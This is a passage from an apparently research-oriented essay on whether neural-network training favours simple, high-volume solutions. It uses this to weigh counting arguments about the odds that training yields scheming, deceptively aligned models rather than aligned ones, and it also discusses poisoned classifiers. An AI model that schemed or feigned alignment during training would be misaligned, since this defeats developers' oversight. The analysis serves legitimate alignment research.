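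If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly produce 10 billion different functions. The chance of even one repeat would be about one in 7 × 10^18. In fact, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r).

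According to this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% and the tenth most common about 0.11%. The choice of distribution barely affected the curve.

The experiment compared each function's probability with its simplicity, measured by the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its 128-bit table of outputs. This complexity depends on how many distinct pieces a compression algorithm needs to build up the table. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the functions with a high probability had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability. The experiment involved no training, and it refutes the assumption that all functions are equally likely for this network.

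However, the formula extends far beyond the data. It implies that probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but the experiment directly covers only about eight of them, because 10 billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion. The formula also gives each tenfold range of ranks about 2.6% of the total probability. If it holds throughout, the 10 billion most common functions account for only about 27% of draws, and most draws produce a function that is individually very rare.

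Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a larger network, a convolutional one with four layers. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, because nobody can list its outputs for every possible photograph. They drew 250 parameter settings at random. There were too many possible labellings to count repeats, so they estimated each labelling's probability with the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. More probable labellings tended to be simpler, in the sense that fewer images lay close to a boundary where the network's answer changes.

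They also checked the Gaussian process approximation against direct sampling. Ten images of handwritten digits have only 1,024 possible binary labellings, and 10 million random draws of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units gave nearly the same probabilities as the approximation. This supports using the approximation for networks of ordinary width, although ten images are a much easier test than 1,000.

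### Weakening the bias

These results show that simple functions fill more space, but not that this is why trained networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the bias towards simple functions and seeing whether generalisation changes too. Earlier researchers could rarely do this, because the spread of the random weights hardly affects the bias in ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. When the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, is large, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its bias weakens.

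Their main network had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. They drew 100 million parameter settings for values of σ_w between 1 and 8, and confirmed that the bias weakened as σ_w grew. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64.

On simple target functions, networks initialised with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those initialised with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 8 networks typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a simpler one. Both performed poorly on very complex targets, where a bias toward simplicity doesn't help. Picking uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

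The σ_w = 8 network still has a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The network generalises badly because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and its bias is too weak to offset that growth.

Suppose each function with a complexity of K bits has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). There are about 2^K such functions, so their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α = 0.9, a particular 20-bit function is still 2^72 times as probable as a particular 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions together are 256 times as probable as the 20-bit functions together. In the random draws, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity for σ_w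 = 1 and concentrated on complex functions for σ_w = 8.

The result for schemers also depends on whether their number grows faster with complexity than their individual probabilities fall. In the σ_w = 1 network, these two rates nearly cancel, so a modest change in either could determine which class is larger.

Mingard and colleagues also used the random draws to predict the results of training. The more inputs a function gets wrong, the less likely it is to fit the training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, they averaged the probability of fitting the training examples over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied that average by the level's total probability in the random draws. The products closely matched how often trained networks ended at each level, for both values of σ_w and for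 several training-set sizes.

The effect of σ_w on generalisation also appeared with images. The researchers trained fully connected tanh networks, with 200 units in each hidden layer, on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Error rates rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. Changing σ_w changes the volume of each function, but it also changes where gradient descent starts and how large its first steps are, so these may explain the effect instead. The Boolean experiment partly addresses this because the random draws predicted the trained networks' behaviour. The image networks were too large for the full prediction.

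### Whether gradient descent samples by volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison between training and random sampling with their seven-input ReLU network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit the training data, and compared how often training found each function with its probability under the Gaussian process. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit all the examples, so they used two variants. One trained more often on the examples the network did worst on, and the other, Adam, adjusts the step size for each parameter.

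The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, when the Gaussian process used a standard deviation of 10 for the weights and biases. With a standard deviation of 1, the agreement was significantly worse. Sampling can therefore resemble training under a suitable measure, but the researchers had some freedom to choose a measure that worked.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Chris Mingard and three colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers defined the network's function by the labels it gave to 100 other images. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) such functions, and a large enough network can produce any of them while still fitting the training images.

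They estimated two probabilities for each function:

- For gradient descent, they trained the network a million times from new random weights. Each run stopped after the first full pass through the data at which the network classified every training image correctly. The share of runs that ended at a function is its probability under SGD.
- For random sampling, they could not wait for random weights to fit 10,000 images. They used the Gaussian process to calculate how very wide networks would label the 100 test images, given the training labels, and drew a million labellings from the result. The share of draws that gave a function is its Bayesian probability.

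The average Bayesian probability of a function was about 10^−30, yet the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

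The researchers also estimated the Bayesian probability of functions that neither method would ever find, by starting from the correct labels and flipping some of them. More than half of the 10^30 functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about 167,000 get three or fewer wrong. The accurate functions still dominated, because a function's probability fell almost exponentially as its errors increased. Nobody can measure these probabilities for SGD, because training would have to find the bad functions often enough to count them. The researchers therefore only conjectured that SGD follows the same pattern over the whole range.

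They found similar agreement for convolutional networks trained to classify pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained to classify film reviews, and a small network trained to classify radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. They also found it with Adam and three other variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker with cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, perhaps because the Gaussian process then required a further approximation.

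The researchers attribute the agreement between training and sampling to the enormous differences in volume between functions. If one function fills 10^20 times as much parameter space as another, gradient descent would need an extremely strong bias toward the second to find it more often. If this explanation is right, training and sampling should agree less when the volumes are more equal. The researchers tested this by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones, which made the Bayesian probabilities less uneven.

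The agreement became much weaker. The Gaussian process had an average error of 5.8% and the trained networks 13.4%. Functions in both samples made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that random sampling had not produced.

Volume is therefore a good guide only when one candidate fills vastly more space than the others. Nobody knows whether that is true of an aligned model and a schemer that do equally well in training. Even with correct labels, the two probabilities agreed only to within about a factor of ten, so we could not infer from a tenfold difference in volume which of the two models training was more likely to find.

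Training details also affected accuracy. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the step size lowered it to 2.14%. The researchers call such differences second-order effects. That is reasonable when asking why a network gets far fewer than half of the images wrong, but not when asking whether it makes one particular rare mistake.

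### Guess and check

Both comparisons replaced random sampling with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues instead used Guess and Check on real networks. Their conclusion, called the volume hypothesis, was that networks generalise mainly because good solutions fill much more of weight space than bad ones, and that gradient descent has only a secondary effect.

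Guess and Check avoids the approximation but is extremely slow. Labelling images by coin toss would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Random networks can fit the examples more or less often than that, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, so these experiments use very few training images.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, for both gradient descent and Guess and Check. Developers normally use Kaiming initialisation, which adjusts the size of the weights to the size of the layer.

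Peleg and Hein's main example is LeNet, a small convolutional network, which had to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after seeing 16 images. They collected 2,000 networks from SGD and 2,000 from Guess and Check, all of which classified those 16 images correctly. With weights between −1 and 1, the SGD networks labelled 83.6% of new images correctly and the randomly drawn ones 82.8%. This looks like strong support for the volume hypothesis, but with better starting weights SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in one of this network's layers by a positive number leaves its labels unchanged.

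The large starting weights had made SGD stop too early. They give the network large outputs, so once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is nearly zero, and so are the gradients SGD uses to update the weights. Training then stops with some images barely on the right side of the boundary between 0s and 7s. From smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary further from the training images, which helps the network classify new images.

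Chiang and colleagues had tried to account for such differences by comparing networks with similar losses. Because larger weights can reduce a ReLU network's loss without changing any predicted label, they first divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights. Peleg and Hein accept this correction for networks of the same shape but argue that it is misleading when the networks differ in width. They instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output can change with the input. With either correction, hardly any randomly drawn networks had losses as low as those of properly trained networks.

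Random guessing would get half of the images wrong. Randomly drawn networks that fit the 16 examples got about 17% wrong, and well-trained ones about 4%. On this task, the architecture explains a large part of the improvement over guessing, but gradient descent removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalise as well as the trained ones fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

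The experiment also shows a problem with predicting the results of training from the initialisation distribution. Drawing this network's weights between −0.2 and 0.2 gives exactly the same distribution over functions as drawing them between −1 and 1, because only the scale differs. Every function therefore has the same parameter-space volume in both cases, yet SGD generalises much better from the smaller weights. Belrose's preferred measure correctly describes the networks before training, but it can't explain this difference, which arises entirely during training. The same effect could account for some of the damage Mingard and colleagues saw when they increased σ_w in their image experiments.

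Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Making it wider improved generalisation under SGD but had little effect on randomly drawn networks, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making it deeper hurt generalisation about equally in both cases, which they attribute to the architecture, though they do not claim that greater depth is always harmful. They confirmed the main results with a fully connected network and a small residual network (a design in which signals can skip layers).

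These results are hard to reconcile with the million training runs on even and odd digits, where random sampling did slightly better than SGD. One difference is the amount of data. Mingard and three colleagues used 10,000 images, and found that agreement became much closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. Sixteen images may be too few for the best functions to dominate the parameter volume that fits the data. Peleg and Hein instead object that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. The check on ten images suggests that this objection is too broad, but it can't show whether the objection holds for 10,000 images, where Guess and Check is infeasible.

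Training for longer is a less likely explanation. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas most runs on even and odd digits stopped as soon as the network fit the data. But Mingard and three colleagues also ran Adagrad, another variant of SGD, for 64 passes after the network fit the data. Its results still correlated well with those of random sampling, and its average error was 1.53%.

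*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the question theoretically. *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

### Networks trained to generalise badly

Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei Wu, Zhanxing Zhu and others (2017), who used an "attack" data set of wrongly labelled examples to vary a standard network's error on new images from a few percent to nearly 100%. A network that learns the attack set along with the real training set can classify every real training example correctly and still get most new images wrong. Mingard and three colleagues also confirmed that their digit classifier could express functions with every level of test error.

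The good and bad networks have the same architecture and fit the same real examples, so something else must explain why ordinary training finds the good ones. These experiments do not show that volume explains it. Training on wrong labels is a directed search, and it can reach a function too rare to appear in any feasible number of random draws. For the same reason, a laboratory that trained a model to pursue a hidden goal would show that suitable parameter settings exist, but not that they are common or that ordinary training would find them.

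Wu and colleagues conjectured that the bad solutions occupy much smaller regions than the good ones. According to Peleg and Hein, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar hypothesis. The Gaussian-process estimates for digits agree with Wu's conjecture, since they assign a far lower probability to functions with many errors. However, those estimates describe infinitely wide networks, not the particular bad networks that people have trained.

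### From image labels to goals

Most of these experiments define a function by its labels on at most 100 test images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they differ elsewhere. Larger test sets quickly become impractical. Mingard and three colleagues estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, so a million samples would become a trillion. Like Watanabe's V(ε), these experiments would not distinguish an aligned model from a schemer that behaved identically on every test input.

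The seven-input networks avoid this problem because the researchers can check all 128 inputs, but nothing that small could have a goal in the sense used in the debate about scheming. The tasks are also all supervised, meaning that every training example comes with the correct answer, and nearly all have only two possible answers. None of the experiments trained a network by rewarding it for completing a long task, which is the kind of training Carlsmith's estimate concerns.

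None of them used a transformer either, and the closest they came to a language model was the recurrent network for film reviews. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bhattamishra and others, *Simplicity bias in transformers and their ability to learn sparse boolean functions*, as one of the works arguing for a bias towards simplicity. Evidence of such a bias in a transformer would not by itself show whether training preserves it.

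Much of the evidence also comes from one group. Ard Louis of the University of Oxford is an author of three of the papers that attribute generalisation mainly to the parameter-function map. Chiang and colleagues also gave the optimiser only a secondary role, but Peleg and Hein found a much larger one. The two sides may disagree less about the largest models. Mingard and colleagues write that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the preference for simplicity that exists before training.

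## Measurements of volume around trained networks

Drawing networks at random works only if a suitable one turns up in a reasonable time, which would never happen for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimate that a network drawn from its initialisation distribution would make nearly the same predictions as the trained model once in 10^360,000,000 tries. They get this estimate by starting at the trained network and working outwards.

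### Measuring outwards from a trained network

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a trained network as the anchor.
2. Decide how much its behaviour may change. Scherlis and Belrose use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. They usually allow an average of 0.01 nats over a set of held-out examples (a nat is about 1.44 bits).
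3. Pick a random direction in parameter space and find how far one can move along it before reaching that limit.
4. Repeat this for many directions, usually 100, and combine the distances into a volume.

The neighbourhood contains every setting that one can reach from the anchor in a straight line without exceeding the limit. If the network has d parameters and r is the distance to the edge in a given direction,

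volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of r^d over all directions).

For a shape on a sheet of paper, d is 2 and the area is π times the average of r².

The neighbourhood around a trained network often has infinite ordinary volume. In one dataset of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the network's answers on those images. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the neighbourhood's probability under the initialisation distribution instead.

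### Why most directions mislead

Because the formula raises r to the power d, a few unusually long directions can account for nearly all of the volume. Suppose a neighbourhood in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along 500 axes and 10 units along the other 500. Its volume is 10^500 times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it extends, so r is typically about 1.41. Since 1.41^1,000 is about 10^149, a typical estimate is about 350 orders of magnitude too small. The average over all directions would be correct, but it depends on directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes. A random draw has roughly one chance in 10^350 of hitting one, so a few thousand more samples would not help.

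Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by importance sampling: they sample more often from the directions likely to contribute most to the volume, then correct for the uneven sampling. In the example, if someone knew which axes were long, they could stretch the random directions tenfold along them, and every sample would give the exact volume. For a real network, one has to estimate which directions are flat. The Adam optimiser's running average of each parameter's squared gradient can help with this, because parameters with small gradients tend to be able to move a long way.

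The corrected estimate is still right on average, so the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m. Underestimates have no such limit, so each result is in effect a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. Using Adam's averages gave clearly larger estimates than uncorrected sampling. However, using the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be ideal for an ellipsoid, barely improved the estimate for a network with 4,810 parameters. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising, and they say it is unclear how close any of their estimates are to the true volume.

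### Training and poisoned networks

The neighbourhood around Pythia 31M shrank rapidly at the start of training, then more smoothly, at a roughly exponential rate. This was expected, because the model had learned more and a smaller volume means a longer description.

They also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. Both learned to classify the same photographs, but one was "poisoned" with an extra training term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. After training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume, with or without importance sampling. The difference in volume also appeared when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. This result is the most relevant to schemers because it suggests that measuring volume can reveal a difference between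 networks that behave the same way on the inputs tested.

For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the two networks' performance on new images also began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison at first only slowed learning. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, and comparing volumes is informative about generalisation only if the networks do about equally well on the training data.

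The initialisation distribution complicates the comparison further. The figure for Pythia 31M works out at about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. Either the volume estimate is much too low, or training has moved many weights to values that are very unlikely under the initialisation distribution. In the second case, the measured volume would fall as the weights grew, even if the region of similar behaviour stayed the same size. The gap between the two classifiers could be partly because the poisoned one has larger weights, or because its lower bound is further below the true volume.

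### What the volume hypothesis claims

Scherlis and Belrose's volume hypothesis is that the architecture gives simple functions more parameter space, and that the optimiser's search for low-loss settings is sensitive to volume. In the strongest version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of a setting depends only on its initial probability and its loss. They think this version is probably false for real networks. Where the loss is shaped like an uneven bowl, gradient descent moves fastest down the steep sides, so the trained weights bunch up more in those directions than they would under Bayesian sampling.

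A weaker version compares whole regions. Let A and B be two sets of settings that fit the training data, such as those that generalise well and those that generalise badly. Then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and the density is P divided by the region's initial volume. The hypothesis is that the volume term is larger than the density term, so training ends in the larger region more often.

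The experiments measured only neighbourhood volumes, not how often ordinary training finds each kind of network. Scherlis and Belrose call their results "broadly consistent" with the hypothesis and say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research. They suggest measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The probability of starting in that set is almost exactly the chance that SGD produces the behaviour, so it would include both terms.

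### The local learning coefficient

A different approach measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, which is what the learning coefficient λ describes. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a local version that considers only settings near one trained network. To estimate it, they start at the trained weights and repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the weights slightly back towards where they started. They then calculate

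estimated λ = Nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained network),

where N is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

An example with one weight shows why this works. If the loss is w² and the backward pull is negligible, the samples form a bell curve proportional to e^(−Nβw²). Their average loss is 1/(2Nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. If the loss is 100w², the samples spread only a tenth as far, but their average loss and the estimate stay the same. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

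Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose units have no thresholds and whose λ can be calculated exactly. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for ordinary networks, so they compared estimates across training settings instead. When they trained a standard image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated λ fell and accuracy on new images rose, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. These results support a link between large volume and good generalisation. They also count against the strongest volume hypothesis, because the step size affected which solutions training found without changing the initialisation distribution or the loss function.

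Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In all but the smallest models, the estimate rose smoothly during training, which fits the shrinking volume that Scherlis and Belrose found. As a check, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed increased almost linearly with its estimated λ (R² of about 0.98). But both quantities also increase with the number of training steps, so they could show a similar relationship even if they were otherwise unrelated. The estimates also change with β, and the value that theory recommends made sampling unstable.

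The strength of the pull back towards the trained weights also affects the estimate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for this effect when the loss is bowl-shaped. With the settings Urdshals and colleagues used, a direction in which the loss is ½μw² contributes ½ × μ/(μ + 10) instead of the full ½. This is half of the proper value at μ = 10 and an eleventh of it at μ = 1. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the loss is, although λ itself does not.

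Ji and colleagues report a further problem in Pythia-1B. With the usual pull toward the trained weights, sampling still changes each weight by several times its size, which is enough to change the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the loss hardly affects the samples. Ji and colleagues instead measured the geometry of one component at a time, within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's average curvature tracked changes in how much removing it affected the model's ability to close brackets, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weak evidence about individual components.

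The two kinds of measurement also give different exponents. λ is usually below d/2 for a neural network, but when Scherlis and Belrose tightened their tolerance, the volume shrank with an exponent of about d/2, as if no direction were free. They suggest that this is because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because the initialisation distribution cuts off the flat directions. The sampling could also produce this exponent, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance along almost any random direction, so r^d shrinks with an exponent of exactly d/2. Free directions would change the exponent only if the samples included the rare directions that lie almost entirely along them.

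### What a neighbourhood leaves out

The absolute volumes depend heavily on the tolerance. If volume scales as the tolerance to the power d/2, making the tolerance ten times as strict would reduce the volume around Pythia 31M by another 15 million orders of magnitude. This matters less when comparing two networks with the same architecture, because both volumes shrink by about the same factor.

The limit applies to an average, which is a more serious problem for questions about goals. Suppose a network's predictions change by 10 nats on one input in 2,000 and stay the same on all the others. The average change is 0.005 nats, well within the usual limit, although 10 nats is enough to make a nearly certain answer about 22,000 times less likely. The neighbourhood of an aligned model could therefore contain parameter settings that produce very bad behaviour in rare situations. For Pythia 31M,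 the held-out set was 20 passages of text, and the limit doesn't directly constrain behaviour that doesn't appear on those passages.

A neighbourhood is also only part of the space that implements a behaviour. Swapping hidden units gives an enormous number of equivalent neighbourhoods elsewhere, but two networks with the same architecture usually have the same number of these copies, so they cancel in a comparison. The neighbourhoods of networks that produce the same behaviour in other ways do not cancel, so comparing schemers with aligned models would require adding up the neighbourhoods of every kind of schemer, including those with goals nobody has thought to test.

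### Measuring the whole region

Pakman and colleagues avoid the problem of separate neighbourhoods by estimating how many settings across the whole parameter space produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The method, Wang–Landau sampling, flips a few of their networks' two-valued weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations it has already visited often. They estimate how many settings produce a combination from how strongly the method has to avoid it. The longest run took 645 hours.

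They wanted to explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD over random sampling, while Yang and colleagues (2026) found that typical low-loss settings often generalised as well as trained networks. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and Yang and colleagues far more data. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with these accuracies on new images for their basic network:

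| Images | Training examples | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume explains more as data accumulate. The clothing results support this whether the optimiser's advantage is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. On digits, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio grows. The typical setting makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent after 30 examples and 2.2 times as many after 600. The ratio is the more useful comparison for someone worried about rare failures,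 and on digits it fits the volume hypothesis less well as data accumulate.

The amount of training data also affects which solutions have the most volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) use this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* to explain why networks trained on little data don't generalise better. Among the parameter settings that fit a small data set, the solutions that training on it finds fill the most space. The solutions that training would find with more data also fit the small set and generalise better, but they fill less space.

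Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the new inputs as well as the training set. They prefer to treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Like the random-sampling experiments, their measurements could not distinguish a schemer from an aligned model that did equally well on the test inputs.

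### Two solutions to one task

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies a small task with a similar ambiguity. A transformer has to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms fit its training data perfectly. "Nested" checks that the brackets pair up properly, whereas "Equal-Count" checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Only Equal-Count accepts strings such as ")(".

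Between equally accurate solutions, a Bayesian learner eventually favours the one with the lower λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 5 in λ, it favours that solution by a factor of roughly 10^20. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the λ of each algorithm. They then trained new networks on data reweighted to raise the λ of the algorithm they wanted to avoid, which changed how many networks learned each algorithm. They acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, and count the result as further evidence for that assumption. But reweighting the data also changes the gradients at every step, so it could have steered training for reasons unrelated to volume.

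None of these studies measured the volumes of an aligned and a misaligned version of the same model, so they do not estimate the ratio needed for a counting argument over parameter settings. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimators can eventually help detect scheming. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimation of λ to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its actions. This is closer to the kind of training Carlsmith has in mind.

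A direct comparison of the two models would need inputs on which they behave differently and a tolerance strict enough to tell them apart on those inputs. If both were fine-tuned from the same language model, it would also need a distribution centred on that model's pretrained weights.

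## How each way of counting changes the predicted odds of misalignment

Without measured volumes for schemers and aligned models, anyone estimating the odds of misalignment has to assume the relevant quantities. An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the odds depend on those assumptions.

### One example, several counts

Suppose a network performs perfectly in training, and it has one of the following goals:

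- There is one aligned goal, and specifying it takes 20 bits.
- There are 2^15 (32,768) misaligned goals, and specifying each of them takes 30 bits. A network with one of these goals performs well only because it is scheming, and the machinery for scheming takes another d bits.

Everything else the network needs is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Counting goals gives odds of 32,768 to 1 in favor of misalignment, regardless of d or the lengths of the descriptions. Counting functions gives the same odds if each goal corresponds to the same number of functions.

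Counting bit settings works like Hubinger's tapes. On a tape of 100 bits, the aligned goal fixes 20 bits and leaves 80 free, so 2^80 tapes implement it. Each misaligned goal fixes 30 + d bits and leaves 70 − d free, so together the misaligned goals account for 2^15 × 2^(70−d) = 2^(85−d) tapes. The odds are therefore

2^(85−d) / 2^80 = 2^(5−d) to 1 for misalignment.

If scheming needs no extra machinery (d = 0), the odds of misalignment are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. At d = 5 the odds are even. At d = 10 they are 1 to 32, a probability of 3%.

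Switching from counting goals to counting bit settings divides the odds of misalignment by 1,024, because the aligned goal's description is 10 bits shorter than the others. Raising d from 0 to 10 divides them by 1,024 again. If the aligned goal were more complicated than the others, the switch would raise the odds instead. For example, if its description took 40 bits instead of 20, counting bit settings would give odds of about 34 million to 1 for misalignment at d = 0.

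The odds of misalignment also depend on how efficiently a network's weights store programs compared with a program tape, which is unknown. When Bushnaq tried to build programs into networks, the constructions needed extra weights that multiplied a program's effective length by some factor greater than one. If that factor is k, the odds become 2^(15 − k(10 + d)) to 1. With k = 2 and d = 0, they are 1 to 32. Two people who agree about every goal and every program could still disagree about whether misalignment is likely because they assume different values of k.

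The table gives the odds of misalignment to alignment under each count.

| What gets equal weight | d = 0 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal | 32,768 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |
| Each of the two classes, aligned and misaligned | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Each bit setting | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| Each bit setting, but with only one goal from each class | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| Each parameter setting, if k = 2 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 33,554,432 |

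The fourth row compares only the simplest member of each class, a shortcut Hubinger uses in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Here the misaligned goals are all equally simple, so each has 1/32,768 of their total weight. At d = 0, the shortcut gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for alignment, while counting every goal gives 32 to 1 against it.

### Counting and simplicity

The commenter who imagined a program that reads its goal from leftover bits called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a short specification leaves more bits free to vary. This can be exactly true in the example. Suppose the misaligned goals all begin with the same 15-bit instruction, "pursue whatever goal the next 15 bits name". Together they have the weight of a single 15-bit description, since 2^15 × 2^−30 = 2^−15. Counting 32,768 ways to be misaligned and specifying misalignment in 15 bits therefore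 describe the same tapes. The aligned goal takes 20 bits, 5 more than the shared instruction, so the odds of misalignment are 2^5 to 1, or 32 to 1.

Critics reply that counting then provides no independent evidence. Belrose and Pope point out that if a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely". People then can't use their intuitions about which goals are simple to work out which ones training favours.

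Carlsmith has a similar worry. He suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean only that there are many of them, which doesn't show that any particular one is simple. For example, if any of 1,000 people in a town could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" starts out more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Calling the first hypothesis simpler would only repeat that it is more probable.

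The critics are right that we can't infer anything about the odds of misalignment from the number of goals without knowing their weights. But once the weights are known, the number still matters. If the example had 32 misaligned goals instead of 32,768, with the same description lengths, the odds of misalignment at d = 0 would be 1 to 32 instead of 32 to 1.

### What every model has to know

In the example, the aligned goal has the shorter description. Hubinger expects the reverse for any complicated training objective. He assumes that every model that does well needs the same world model and optimisation procedure, so only the models' objectives can make their descriptions differ in length.

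A commenter on the talk disputed that the world models are equal. A schemer can only do what its developers reward if its world model contains the full training objective. Suppose this takes T bits. An aligned model could store those T bits as its objective and leave them out of its world model. It would then be simpler than the schemer, which needs T bits plus a goal of its own. If the aligned model also keeps the T bits in its world model, its objective only has to point to them. In both cases, both models need the T bits, so these cancel in the comparison and making the training objective more complicated no longer favours the schemer.

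Hubinger partly anticipates this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A listener suggested that a deceptive model must be more complex because it has to represent both its own goal and the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer specification. Each time it runs, the model can work out what training rewards, so its weights need not store the result, which exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for a particular input.

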